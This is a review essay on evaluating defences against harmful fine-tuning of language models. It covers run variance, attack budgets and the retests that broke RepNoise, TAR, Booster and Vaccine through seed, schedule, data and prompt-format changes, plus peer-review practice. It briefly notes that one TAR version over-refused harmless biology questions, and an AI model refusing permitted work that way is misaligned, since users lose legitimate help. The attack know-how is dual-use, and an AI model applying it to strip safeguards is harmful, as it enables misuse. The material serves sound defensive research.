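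Some recent papers rely less on the easiest options, though there are too few examples here to establish a trend. Liu and colleagues updated all the parameters of three instruction-tuned models, used maths and news classification as well as film reviews, and added tests from HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used only LoRA, but trained four instruction-tuned models on five data sets and compared two judges. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* also started from instruction-tuned models and used general instructions as its training data. None of these experiments tested reinforcement fine-tuning.

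### How many runs a result needs

Even a well-chosen model, task and judge can give a different score when the experiment is repeated. To measure this variation, Fraser and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and on an equally large part of Alpaca, 14,624 examples each. They made five passes through the data, saved the model after each pass, and did every run with five random seeds, which change chance elements such as the order of the examples. Including the versions trained on Llama's own answers, this gave 150 saved models, which they tested on SORRY-Bench.

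Fine-tuning on the original data sets substantially increased compliance in every case, so the general finding held up, but the size of the increase was less stable. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B after four passes through Dolly complied with 73% or 82% of the requests, depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 out of 440 answers. Scores also varied when the researchers tested the same saved model five times, because it generated its words partly at random, as most chatbots do. The scores of fine-tuned models varied more than those of the originals.

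The Booster paper also reports different scores for runs that should be equivalent. Setting either λ or α to zero turns Booster into ordinary safety training, so those runs should match the undefended model's score of 33.7, but they scored 27.0 and 31.8. Booster itself scored 8.3 in the main results and 4.0 in another table at what appear to be the same settings. Chance is the most likely explanation, though the set-ups may have differed in some other way.

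A rough calculation shows how much repetition this calls for. If one method's score varies between runs with standard deviation σ, the difference between two methods' averages over n runs each has a standard error of σ√(2/n). For a true difference of d points to be at least twice that error,

n ≥ 8σ² / d²

A range of nine points across five runs suggests a standard deviation (σ) of about 3.9 points. Distinguishing a 10-point difference from chance then takes two runs of each method, a five-point difference takes five, and a three-point difference takes 14. These figures are for the most variable case, so many experiments would need fewer runs. By this standard, Booster's 25-point improvement on film reviews is unlikely to be due to chance, but its four-point improvement on AlpacaEval could be. Surgery's average lead of 5.5 points over Lisa would need four or five runs of each, or fewer if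 averaging over several settings has removed some of the noise.

For an alignment-stage defence, researchers should repeat the safety training too, since chance affects both stages. This is practical at the scale of the Booster experiment, where five complete runs with the defence and five without would take about 13 hours. Repetition is harder with commercial services. One GPT-4o-mini job cost Fraser and colleagues $17.42 on Alpaca and $37.95 on Dolly, so they repeated the training only on Alpaca. OpenAI also flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of the test prompts, and they had to drop ten of those prompts.

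Given a fixed budget, they suggest that five runs of one model may be more useful than single runs of five models. That is right when the claim is that one defence beats another by a few points. But five runs on Llama2-7B can't show that a defence works in general. That requires a test on a different model, since SafeLoRA had opposite results on Llama and Qwen.

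## How strong an attacker a defence must be tested against

Repeating an experiment five times shows how much its result varies by chance, but not what would happen if the attacker trained for longer, changed a setting or used different data. Nobody can test every such change, so researchers who propose a defence have to decide which attackers they mean to stop.

### Four conditions and an attack budget

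*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024) sets conditions on resistance, stability, generalisation and trainability that a defence must meet for the model to count as "immunised". In the formulas below, M_t is an ordinary safety-trained model and M*_t is the defended model, each after t steps of further training. f measures harmfulness, and g measures performance on other tasks. The defender chooses φ, the highest harmfulness they will accept.

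Resistance concerns harmful training. A defence has strong resistance if the attacker never succeeds, however long they train:

f(M*_t) ≤ φ for every t

With weak resistance the attacker succeeds eventually, and the defender tries to postpone the step at which that happens:

t_break = the smallest t for which f(M*_t) > φ

An attacker limited to T training steps fails if t_break is greater than T. This limit is the attack budget, which could also be measured in examples, computing power or money. A claim of weak resistance means little without a value for T, because almost any defence can withstand a short enough attack.

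The other conditions rule out defences that resist attack but are no use to anyone:

- Stability: before any attack, the defended model performs about as well as the ordinary one, so g(M*_0) ≈ g(M_0).
- Generalisation: a defence prepared with one set of harmful examples also resists an attack that uses others. These may show the same kind of harm (in-domain) or a different kind (cross-domain).
- Trainability: the defended model can still learn a harmless task in about the usual number of steps, so g(M*_t1) ≈ g(M_t2) with |t1 − t2| ≤ ε.

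Rosati and colleagues treat trainability as optional, since a model that nobody could retrain would still be safe. They include it because honest users who couldn't adapt a model would have a good reason to remove its defence. Huang and colleagues' survey uses "stability" to mean something closer to trainability.

A strict defender can set the threshold φ at the harmfulness of the safety-trained model before the attack. A more lenient defender can require only that the defended model end up less harmful than an undefended model would. Rosati and colleagues don't regard meeting the lenient threshold as a real defence, though they think it is a reasonable early goal on difficult data. Booster's small improvement on general instructions met only the lenient threshold.

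The researchers' small demonstration shows why resistance alone isn't enough. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat to produce refusals while raising its loss on harmful answers, then attacked it with 300 harmful examples. After 75 steps, its average harmfulness rating was 1.22 on a scale from 1 to 5, the same as the original model's before any attack. But one sample answer was a string of disconnected words, and the model could no longer learn a harmless task. The researchers acknowledge that such a short attack can't establish either kind of resistance.

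### A dispute about the size of the budget

*Training-time domain authorization could be helpful for safety*, a forum post about this line of research, describes the aim as making unwanted training impossible, hard or expensive for an imagined attacker. A critic on the forum asked how much that attacker could spend. Rosati and colleagues had tested one pass through 10,000 examples, which the critic called tiny compared with pre-training. The critic thought a defence meant to stop the open-source community from unlocking a model would have to withstand an effort costing at least $1 million. A defence against China or a large terrorist group would have to withstand spending of 1% to 10% of the cost of training the model from scratch, and the critic saw no promising way to achieve that.

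In their reply, the researchers conceded most of this. They had no particular budget in mind, their simulated attacks were very small, and the relation between a defence's strength and the budget needed to overcome it still had to be worked out. A defence would not affect a group that could train its own model from scratch. But they maintained that stopping everyone else would still be valuable, especially if leading models came to cost billions of dollars and governments could trace anyone who trained one from scratch.

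The critic was right about the scale. At 500 tokens per example, the attack processes five million tokens, and Llama 2's pre-training used 400,000 times as many. An attacker with 1% to 10% of that budget could train for 4,000 to 40,000 times as long as the simulated attacker.

The right budget to test against depends on the attacker. One modified copy of an open-weight model can reach many users, so the publisher has to consider the best-funded person willing to modify the model and release the result. The typical user's budget matters much less. But once breaking a defence would cost the attacker more than their best alternative, strengthening it further doesn't reduce the added risk.

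The modest claim that a defence "raises the attacker's cost" also means more when the cost is stated in dollars. Rosati and colleagues cite earlier work in which less than $200 of training brought refusal rates close to zero in a series of Llama 2 models. A defence that raised the price tenfold, to $2,000, would deter hardly anyone with a serious purpose, while a 5,000-fold increase, to $1 million, would probably deter most people.

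A university group can't spend $1 million on each test. It can still report t_break, or that harmfulness was rising when the money ran out, so that readers can compare the result with the attacker they have in mind. Later researchers, using budgets that the critic would also have called tiny, overcame most of the defences they tested.

### The lesson from image classifiers

Machine-learning researchers had been through a similar argument about image classifiers. An attacker can alter an image so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the classifier mislabels it. Many researchers proposed defences, tested them against known attacks and reported success. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten published methods for detecting altered images. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues again found that published defences failed against attacks designed for them.

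An adaptive attack is one chosen or tuned with knowledge of the defence. It is the appropriate test whenever a real attacker could study the defence, as anyone can when the method is published and the weights are downloadable. Rosati and colleagues ask people who propose defences to try such attacks themselves and to disclose the conditions under which their defence breaks.

One can check whether an existing attack was strong enough without devising a new kind. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) repeats advice from Carlini and colleagues (2019) to plot an attack's success against the number of iterations and make sure that doubling the iterations doesn't increase success. Few plausible attackers can run 100 iterations but not 1,000. The same reasoning applies to fine-tuning steps.

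The comparison with images is inexact. Changing a model's weights gives an attacker far more freedom than slightly altering a picture, which makes defence harder. But each attempt requires a training run, so trying many attacks takes more compute. The extra compute matters little for a seven-billion-parameter model and more for a very large one.

### RepNoise and TAR under a second test

Two defences from 2024 became the test cases for language models. One was RepNoise, which turns a model's activations on harmful text into noise. The RepNoise paper reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful test questions after an attack with 10,000 harmful examples.

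TAR begins with a similar step, and its training against simulated attacks then minimises

λ_TR · average over simulated attacks of L_TR(attack(w)) + λ_retain · L_retain(w)

where attack(w) is the model after a simulated attack on the weights w. For dangerous knowledge, L_TR is low when the attacked model is very uncertain about the next token. L_retain is low when the model keeps its ordinary abilities, and the two λ values balance these aims. Tamirisa and colleagues tested it with multiple-choice questions that stand in for knowledge useful in making weapons. After 26 different fine-tuning attacks, a model protected by TAR answered an average of 35.2% of the biosecurity questions correctly, compared with 70.5% for an undefended model and 25% for guessing. The protection was expensive, since accuracy on harmless subjects fell from 67.3% to 54.7%.

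Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested both again. Xiangyu Qi had also led the 2023 demonstrations on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Carlini was a co-author. They used the models that the designers had released, consulted the designers, and mostly kept to the attacks that the original papers claimed to withstand. They then varied one thing at a time:

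| What they varied | RepNoise | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed, over five runs | At two of three learning rates, the worst run was almost as harmful as the undefended model | In the worst runs of three attacks, accuracy exceeded 60%. The original paper had reported near-guessing for two and about 45% for the third |
| Training code | A standard public program broke the defence more consistently | The same program generally made attacks steadier and more successful |
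| Learning-rate schedule | No separate test | An attack that had sometimes failed became consistently successful |
| Prompt format, with no further training | No test | An early version went from about 25% accuracy to above 45% |
| Training data | 100 harmless examples largely restored harmful answers | Data without weapons knowledge largely restored accuracy |

The seed result is the most serious problem for the original papers because it needed the smallest change. RepNoise's designers had switched off shuffling of the training data, so their attack ran the same way every time. When Qi and colleagues also switched it off, they reproduced the published figures. The original result was accurate, but it covered only one of the many runs an attacker could make.

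Reporting the worst of five runs may look like a way to exaggerate. For a claim about security it is fair, because an attacker can repeat the attack and keep the best result. If each run succeeds with probability q, at least one of n independent runs succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

An attack that works 30% of the time has an 83% chance of working at least once in five attempts. For a company that carelessly fine-tunes a model once, the average success rate is the better guide.

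The prompt-format result involved no fine-tuning. The usual test compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A to D as its next token. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama 3's ordinary chat format and had GPT-4o or a person read the full answer, the early TAR model got nearly twice as many right, so it had still contained some of the knowledge. A later version of TAR no longer had this weakness, but it too often refused to answer harmless biology questions.

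The results with harmless data also undermine the designers' explanation of why their defences worked. If a defence had removed some knowledge, training on data without that knowledge couldn't bring it back. Qi and colleagues conclude that RepNoise and TAR probably suppress information without deleting it. That is consistent with evidence that other models can stop refusing harmful requests but still recognise them.

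They also looked for the cause of TAR's uneven results. In the failed attacks, training became unstable in the first few steps, which seems to have damaged the model before it could learn anything. This didn't happen under a different schedule. Tamirisa and colleagues had met a similar problem while developing TAR, when an earlier loss disrupted only the first steps of a simulated attack. They changed the loss, but this apparently fixed the problem only for the attacks they simulated.

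Averages can hide such weaknesses. The version of the TAR paper that Qi and colleagues examined averaged its results over 28 attacks. Of those on biosecurity, 20 used the same data and differed only in their settings. Two of the 28 used LoRA, and these broke the defence, as Tamirisa and colleagues had themselves reported. Suppose that 26 attacks leave a model at 30% accuracy and two restore it to 65%. The average is 32.5%, which looks like success, yet an attacker who tries LoRA gets 65%. For a claim about security, the relevant figure is

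max over attacks a of harm(a)

and not the mean. The version of the TAR paper that appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025 claims resistance to hundreds of fine-tuning steps, where the one that Qi and colleagues cite claimed up to 5,000.

Qi and colleagues say that RepNoise and TAR may still make attacks harder in some cases, and some attacks on TAR remained unreliable. The researchers tested only these two defences, on models of seven and eight billion parameters, but two well-documented cases are enough to support their strongest conclusion, that a careful-looking evaluation can easily mislead.

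### Six defences under longer training

Zloczower and colleagues asked what happens when the attacker keeps the same attack and simply continues. They surveyed 15 defences and sorted them by what each one trains the model to withstand:

| Approach | Limit fixed before release | Defences they tested |
|---|---|---|
| Keep safety training stable under small changes to the model | The size of the changes | Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning |
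| Simulate an attack and penalise its result | The length of the simulated attack | Booster, CTRAP |
| Make harmful learning damage the model's general abilities | The data used to link the two | SDD |
| Remove harmful information from the activations | The activations at the time of training | None (RepNoise belongs here) |

One objection to defences against harmful fine-tuning is that each is designed for a limited attacker, while a real attacker can keep going past the limit. This is a reason to expect the defences to fail, but it doesn't prove that they will. A model trained against a short simulated attack might also resist a longer one, just as a model trained on some examples can handle new ones, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

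The researchers applied each of the six defences to Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B-β. They attacked each defended model at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs, and attacked the four undefended models the same way. Each attack used LoRA to train the model on 9,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails for three passes (3,375 steps). At 21 points during each attack, they used StrongREJECT to score the model's answers to 1,000 harmful prompts from 0 to 1, and measured its general ability with 600 multiple-choice questions.

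In all 72 defended runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, but some of the increases were small. They ranged from 0.022 to 0.520, with an average of 0.372. A comparison with the undefended models is more informative. After three passes at the highest learning rate, the six defended versions of Llama-3.1 finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528, so the choice of defence made practically no difference to that model at that rate.

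Other cases were less uniform. These are some results at the highest learning rate:

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | 0.013 → 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.028 → 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Peak of 0.363, then 0.241 at the end | 0.455 → 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 → 0.378 |

Vaccine clearly failed, because the attacker ended up with a model that was both more harmful and more capable than the one they started with. The attack on VAA with Qwen3 is harder to call a success, because the resulting model did little better than guessing. VAA on Zephyr resisted the attack at every learning rate. But the defended model was already much less capable than the undefended Zephyr, which scored 0.664 for ability, so it would have trouble meeting the stability condition.

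Zloczower and colleagues conclude that in most cases the defences delay the attack without preventing it. Even the claim of delay may be too strong, because in most of the defended runs harmfulness rose during the first pass, over the same range of training as in the undefended model.

The experiment was limited to one data set and one kind of attack, with one random seed per run. SAM-unlearning was designed to remove biological knowledge, so the researchers had to adapt it. They also chose the settings for four of the defences partly with the same questions they used to measure ability. More runs might change the order of the six defences, but would be unlikely to overturn a result as consistent as the one on Llama-3.1.

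Three passes through 9,000 examples is also a small amount of training. At 500 tokens per example, it comes to 13.5 million tokens, roughly 1/150,000 of Llama 2's pre-training. That is far less than either of the critic's proposals, and the attack was not adapted to any of the defences. A defence that fails this attack doesn't need a stronger test, but VAA on Zephyr does, because nobody knows what a longer attack would do to it.

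### Searching for the worst case

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) varies every setting of an attack to search for its most damaging version. The public toolkit runs nine attacks, including ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data. For each attack on each model, it tries 40 configurations and reports the one that makes the model most harmful without lowering its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by more than a tenth.

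Without the limit on lost ability, the search could push Qwen3-8B to its most harmful score while its accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 59% to 18%. Such a model complies with every request but has little knowledge left, so its high score exaggerates the danger.

With the limit in place, at least one attack raised the StrongREJECT score above 0.74 on every one of the 21 models. Five of those were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had defended and released. TAR did best of the five, lowering the worst score by 0.12 from 0.88, but it had already cut MMLU-Pro accuracy from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack. About eight percentage points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. CRL, another of the five, made no difference to the average malicious attack, but it reduced the damage done by harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, which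 would benefit a careless customer.

Hossain and colleagues then built seven defences themselves and applied each to three models. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD left the average score after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended model's. CTRL and T-Vaccine ruined the Llama models' general ability, and the attacked models still scored at least 0.70 for harmfulness. The researchers used default settings from the original papers, so better tuning might have helped some of these defences.

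Casper and colleagues observe in their review that people who propose defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while tests by others put the best at several hundred. Part of the gap probably comes from the designers' motives. A designer who finds a successful attack usually improves the defence, and stops looking for attacks once the known ones fail. Tamirisa and colleagues, for example, say they added attacks when intermediate versions of their defence, TAR, broke.

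Open-weight models also face attacks that need no training, and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports that these succeed against some models built to resist harmful fine-tuning.

### From a failed test to "the defence does not work"

Critics often go straight from a successful attack to the conclusion that a defence is useless. The full argument needs these premises:

- They tested the defence that its designers proposed.
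- The attacker had only the access, methods and budget that the designers claimed to withstand.
- The attack produced a model that was harmful and still useful.
- The attack was about as easy as it would have been without the defence.

Qi and colleagues have strong evidence on the first of these because they used the released models. Results are less certain when testers rebuild a defence, as with SAM-unlearning, which they moved to a different task. They are more certain when several groups rebuild the same defence and it fails each time. Booster, for example, did poorly in both of the 2026 studies, which used different code and different attacks.

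Whether an attack tests what a defence's designers claimed depends on how clearly they stated the claim. RepNoise's designers acknowledged that a high learning rate could break their defence, so an attack that uses one only confirms what they said. Changing the random seed is a fair test, because nobody claims to protect only against attackers who are allowed a single attempt. Qi and colleagues compare a good claim to the rating of a safe. One standard rating certifies that a safe will withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. Breaking in after an hour doesn't disprove that rating, though a buyer who expected the safe to last overnight would still be mistaken.

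Requiring the attacked model to be useful protects some defences from unfair criticism. CTRAP and SDD are meant to let harmful training proceed while it damages the model's abilities, so a high harmful score alone doesn't refute them, and a critic must also measure those abilities. By that standard, the attack on CTRAP with Zephyr mostly succeeded, because the model lost only about an eighth of its ability score.

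The premise about ease matters only for some claims. If designers say that no attacker within their threat model can succeed, one success refutes them, however expensive it was. If they say that their defence raises the cost, the critic has to compare costs:

cost multiple = t_break with the defence / t_break without it

A multiple close to one means the defence does almost nothing, while a multiple of ten would be a modest success even though the attacker eventually wins. Comparing scores only at the end of a long run can't distinguish these cases, so Zloczower and colleagues' intermediate measurements are more useful than their headline result about 72 runs.

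### A defence meant only for a service

The hardest case for critics is a defence that nobody intended for open weights. Suppose a provider runs all the training, sets the learning rate and the number of passes, and lets customers supply only the data. Its claim is much narrower than a publisher's. If D is a data set and s the training settings, a publisher of open weights needs

f(train(M*, D, s)) ≤ φ for every D and every s within the attack budget

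whereas the provider needs

f(train(M*, D, s₀)) ≤ φ for every D that the service accepts

with its own settings s₀. The results above then divide as follows:

| What made the defence fail | Does it count against the service claim? |
|---|---|
| A different random seed | Yes, if customers can submit a job more than once |
| Different training code | Yes, unless the provider will run the designers' own code |
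| A different learning rate or schedule | No, while the provider fixes both |
| More passes through the data | No, while the provider limits the total |
| More harmful examples, or examples from another source | Yes, up to the limits that the claim states |
| Harmless data | Yes |
| The ordinary chat format | Yes |
| Direct changes to the weights or activations | No, because customers never have them |

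A defence that makes only the narrow claim therefore doesn't have to withstand some of the most effective attacks, but it still has to withstand the easiest ones. A provider can't control which honest customers bring data that happens to weaken the model, and it can't assume that every fine-tuning job will get a random seed with which the defence happens to work.

Vaccine, for example, was designed with fine-tuning services in mind. In its harshest test mixture, the model saw 200 harmful examples 20 times each, or 4,000 presentations. Zloczower and colleagues' attack used 27,000, almost seven times as many, with no ordinary data mixed in. A provider that limits customers to small uploads and screens out mostly harmful ones could reasonably say that this attack is outside what it claims to defend against. It would have more trouble dismissing the original paper's own results, in which Vaccine's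 benefit shrank as the share of harmful data rose, because that weakness falls within the claim.

Testing a defence as if the model's weights were open can also leave out part of the protection some defences offer. Antibody, one of the 15 defences in Zloczower and colleagues' survey, has one stage before release and another during fine-tuning, which counts some of the customer's examples more than others. The survey left out the second stage because only a provider can run it. An attack on the first stage alone would show how well Antibody protects a model whose weights are published, but would show little about how well it protects one that a provider fine-tunes for customers.

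Hossain and colleagues came closest to testing the narrow claim. They weakened the LoRA attack to at most 64 training steps, with only 2% of the data harmful, and tuned two defences against it. They then searched again for the best weak attack on each defended model. After tuning, Booster reduced the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Their version of TAR reduced it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The full-strength attack still produced a score of at least 0.82 against every version of both defences.

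The Qwen3 result is the best evidence here that a defence can fail badly on open weights and still be worth using in a service. The success is limited, however, because 64 steps at 16 examples per step is only about one pass through 1,000 examples, and ordinary customers often ask for more. A provider would need to know how quickly the protection fades between 64 steps and the longest job it sells.

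It would also have to keep control of the settings in practice, which OpenAI does not. For a service like OpenAI's, a defence's designers have to test every combination of settings it offers, including several jobs in a row on the same model, and a failure at an unusual learning rate still counts against the defence. AWS sets narrower limits for its Nova models, so there are fewer combinations to test and the claim is easier to defend.

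## How reviewers judge these set-ups

Peer reviewers are often the first to ask whether a paper's attacker was strong enough or its data realistic enough. At ICLR and NeurIPS, two of the largest machine-learning conferences, several reviewers assess each submission, the researchers reply, and a senior reviewer called an area chair recommends a decision. One group working on harmful fine-tuning was so unhappy with its reviews that it published advice on answering them.

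### A survey that began as a reply

Huang and colleagues gave the advice in the first version of their survey, in September 2024. They wrote that top conferences had rejected some of the first papers on defences against harmful fine-tuning. They thought some of the reasons were sound, but blamed other rejections on reviewers who didn't yet understand the attack. In an appendix they answered seven questions about designing experiments, drawing on their "bitter submission experience". They recommended the list to researchers whose reviewers doubted that a set-up was realistic.

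The last question Huang and colleagues answered was why they studied fine-tuning services instead of users who fine-tune their own copy of a model. They replied that the second setting had two serious problems, the lack of a clear motive and the difficulty of any defence. They then asked reviewers not to reject a paper mainly for its attack setting, since most methods could easily be extended to services. They wrote that reviewers should concentrate on "technical correctness" instead of "nitpicking".

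A second version from 2024 kept all of this. The current one, a manuscript submitted to the computing society ACM, has the same seven questions but much less about reviewers:

| Passage | 2024 versions | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the answers | Personal opinion and experience of submitting papers | Personal opinion |
| Suggested use | Designing experiments and answering reviewers | General interest |
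| What reviewers may demand | Warnings under four of the seven questions | One remark that reviewers are less likely to question GPT-4 as a judge |
| Request not to reject over the attack setting | Present | Absent |
| Two problems with the open-weight setting | Present | Present |

The last two rows matter most for papers such as RepNoise and TAR. In 2024, Huang and colleagues criticised the open-weight setting but also asked reviewers not to penalise papers for using it. The current version keeps only the criticism, so a reviewer who consults it will find reasons to doubt such papers and no request for leniency. The group may have changed its mind or decided that complaints about reviewers didn't belong in a journal article.

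### The requests researchers should expect

The 2024 warnings are the most specific account of what reviewers wanted:

| Choice in the experiment | Response that Huang and colleagues expected |
|---|---|
| An open classifier judges the answers | A request for GPT-4 scores |
| LoRA is the only training method | A request for full fine-tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback |
| The researchers did the safety training themselves | A request to repeat the experiment on Llama2-7B-chat, which Meta had safety-trained |
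| The defender has only safety examples | Possibly rejection, because some reviewers find even this assumption too strong |

The first two requests make an experiment more expensive. Huang and colleagues advised researchers to use GPT-4 and the same evaluation tasks as the most cited papers if they could afford to, and suggested cheaper options for everyone else. If they are right about reviewers, groups with less money are at a disadvantage.

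That doesn't make the requests unreasonable. The request for Llama2-7B-chat is the strongest, because researchers' own safety training can be as poor as it was in the *Vaccine* experiment. Asking for full fine-tuning is fair if the researchers claim to protect open weights, but much less fair if they claim to protect a service that uses only LoRA. A second judge can reveal a measurement error, though it no longer needs to be GPT-4.

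All of this comes from one group's account of its own rejections, and Huang and colleagues are probably not neutral about the reviewers who rejected their papers. They quote no reviews and don't count how often they received each request.

*ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025) offers a more precise way to sort such complaints. It calls a point in a review "misinformed" if it is a criticism based on a false premise or a question that the paper already answers. Most of the requests above aren't misinformed in this sense. A reviewer who wants GPT-4 scores may be asking for too much evidence, but hasn't made a factual mistake. The objection that no provider has safety examples is misinformed, at least for providers that do their own safety training. So is the claim that customers of fine-tuning services never choose the number of passes, since OpenAI lets them.

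Rejection is also the usual outcome for a submission on any subject. ICLR accepted 5,355 of the 19,525 valid submissions to its 2026 conference, or 27.4%. The rate was 38.9% among the 13,763 that received a decision, because many researchers had withdrawn their papers. If each submission has a 27.4% chance, and the outcomes are independent, the probability that a group's next three submissions all fail is

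(1 − 0.274)³ ≈ 0.38

The rate may have been different in 2024, but a few rejections don't need a special explanation such as reviewers' ignorance of the topic.

Still, the complaint has some merit. ICLR needed 18,054 reviewers in 2026, who wrote about four reviews each, and they can't all have known the details of a small field. Ryu and colleagues believe that review quality is falling at most AI conferences as submissions increase.

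### Three papers at ICLR 2025

Reviewers soon began accepting papers on the subject. The survey group keeps a public reading list, git-disl's *awesome_LLM-harmful-fine-tuning-papers* (2024). In early 2025 the group announced there that ICLR 2025 had accepted 12 papers on harmful fine-tuning, although the list labels 13 as accepted at ICLR 2025. Five more entries link to OpenReview, where ICLR publishes its reviews, but name no conference. Even if ICLR had rejected all five, it would have accepted 13 of the 18, or 72%. That figure is probably too high for the whole field, since people compiling such a list are more likely to miss rejected papers.

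Booster, TAR and the study that retested TAR were all accepted. This comparison uses the decisions and the published papers, not the reviews, so it can't show what the reviewers objected to, how the researchers replied or which experiments they added. It also includes no rejected defences because, without the reviews, a missing conference name doesn't show whether reviewers rejected a paper, or why.

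The decisions are still informative. Huang and colleagues presented Booster as an oral, a format conferences reserve for a small share of accepted papers. Tamirisa and colleagues presented TAR as a poster. The same conference accepted the study by Qi and colleagues, who warned against relying too heavily on such defences in their current state.

A conference can reasonably accept both a defence and a paper that breaks it. TAR, for example, introduced a method that others could test, and Qi and colleagues tested it. Reviewers judge whether a submission adds something worth knowing, normally without running the code, so acceptance is weak evidence that a defence works. Booster was given an oral presentation, but it did poorly when two other groups retested it in 2026.

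### From "root cause" to "probable cause"

Booster's abstract changed between the first preprint and the conference version. In September 2024, Huang and colleagues wrote that they were the first to show that harmful perturbation "should be the root cause" of the loss of safety. Harmful perturbation is their term for the change that a training step on harmful data makes to a model's weights. In the ICLR abstract, they wrote that it "could be a probable cause" and dropped the claim to be first. The project page has the older wording.

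The weaker wording fits the evidence better. Researchers can test whether something is a cause by reducing it and seeing whether the effect shrinks. Booster does this, and the harmful score fell sharply when the customer's task was film reviews but only slightly when it was general instructions.

A root cause would also have to explain the other cases in which models lose their safety training, including some that involve no harmful data. Perhaps harmless examples push the weights in the same direction as harmful ones. The survey includes some evidence from Huang and colleagues, who trained a model on maths problems alone. The model's loss on harmful answers fell, meaning those answers became more probable, but its harmful score did not rise significantly. The loss fell less than it did with harmful data, so the change may have been too small to matter, but the result doesn't suggest a simple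 link between the loss and the harmful score.

The abstract changed between submission and publication, so a reviewer may have asked for the change. A co-author could equally have asked for it, or the group could have reconsidered its original claim. Tamirisa and colleagues also scaled down their claim about how much fine-tuning TAR withstands. Reviewers may have had a useful influence in both cases, but the timing alone doesn't establish that.

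It helps to check which version a later paper cites. A critic who attacks Booster for claiming to have found the root cause is attacking a claim that no longer appears in the published abstract.

### Is an unrealistic attacker a reason to reject?

When Huang and colleagues asked reviewers to put technical correctness first, they assumed that a reviewer can judge the technical work separately from the attacker. This is true for some papers. If researchers measure how a model's refusals weaken during training, who supplied the data doesn't affect whether the measurement is correct. Guo and colleagues' explanation of why harmless data damages safety doesn't depend on there being an attacker.

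Reviewers are also bad at predicting which settings will matter. If a conference had rejected every early experiment on small open-weight models as unrealistic, it would have rejected evidence that AWS can use today.

Saying that a defence makes a model "resist harmful fine-tuning" means little without saying who the attacker is, what data they use and how long they fine-tune for. A reviewer who asks for these details is checking whether the claim is correct.

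Researchers first had this argument about image classifiers. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Justin Gilmer and colleagues complained that papers on defences had mostly studied abstract games unrelated to any specific security concern. In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022), Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues used industrial case studies to argue that research on attacks had diverged from what attackers do in practice. On the strictest version of this view, a result about an attacker who doesn't exist is useless to anyone protecting a real system.

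The strict version goes too far because it ignores the direction of the error. Let T be the set of attacks that an experiment covers and R the set that a real attacker could carry out. Suppose that a defence keeps harmfulness at or below an acceptable level φ for every attack in T. Then

if R ⊆ T, harm(a) ≤ φ for every a in R

so a defence that withstands an unrealistically strong attacker will withstand a realistic one too. No experiment covers every attack in T, but a test that is too hard is still a safe kind of mistake. An attack paper needs something different. If the researchers show that one attack a in T succeeds, the result applies to a real system only if a is also in R.

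| Result | If the attacker in the experiment was too strong | If the attacker was too weak |
|---|---|---|
| The attack works on an undefended model | May overstate the danger | The real danger is at least as great |
| The defence holds | Reassuring | May overstate the protection |
| The defence fails | May not matter in the real setting | The defence would fail there too |

A reviewer who writes only that the threat model is "unrealistic" hasn't said whether the paper is being judged as an attack or a defence. The complaint is no reason to reject a defence that has held against an attacker with more access than any customer has, but it may be decisive against an attack that breaks a service's model using powers its customers lack.

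A paper could also test a defence against millions of dollars' worth of fine-tuning and still leave out the attack that a sensible attacker would try first. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to retraining is an incomplete test for open-weight models. People who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal activations at much lower cost, without changing the weights.

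Instead of rejecting a paper, reviewers can ask the researchers to restrict their claim to the attacker they tested. This works when the restricted claim is still interesting, but not when the paper never specifies the attacker, because then nobody can tell how far to restrict the claim. Huang and colleagues were right that reviewers shouldn't reject a paper just because they would have preferred another setting, but wrong to treat the setting as separate from technical correctness, at least for defences.

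### What conferences ask of reviewers

Conference rules leave most judgements about set-ups to the reviewer. As of 2025, ICLR asked reviewers in its guide to consider whether a paper was well motivated and whether it supported its claims, and told them that a valuable paper needn't have state-of-the-art results. A reviewer could mark a paper down on either question for assuming an unrealistic attacker. NeurIPS told its reviewers to reward researchers for being open about limitations, which should make it safer to admit that a defence has been tested only against LoRA.

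ICML, another large machine-learning conference, tells reviewers to read submissions "carefully, critically, and with empathy". It encourages them to read the supplementary material but doesn't require it, so some reviewers may not see results from a second random seed or other data if a group puts them in an appendix. ICML's scale also includes a "weak accept" and a "weak reject", which reviewers can use for papers that could go either way. Many papers with a sound experiment and an inflated claim probably deserve one of these two scores.

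Conferences also differ on whether reviewers may ask for more experiments. The 2025 Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL) told its reviewers not to request any, according to its *instruction for rebuttal*. Researchers could ignore such requests, and area chairs were not to penalise them for doing so. That rule would have barred most of the demands that Huang and colleagues describe.

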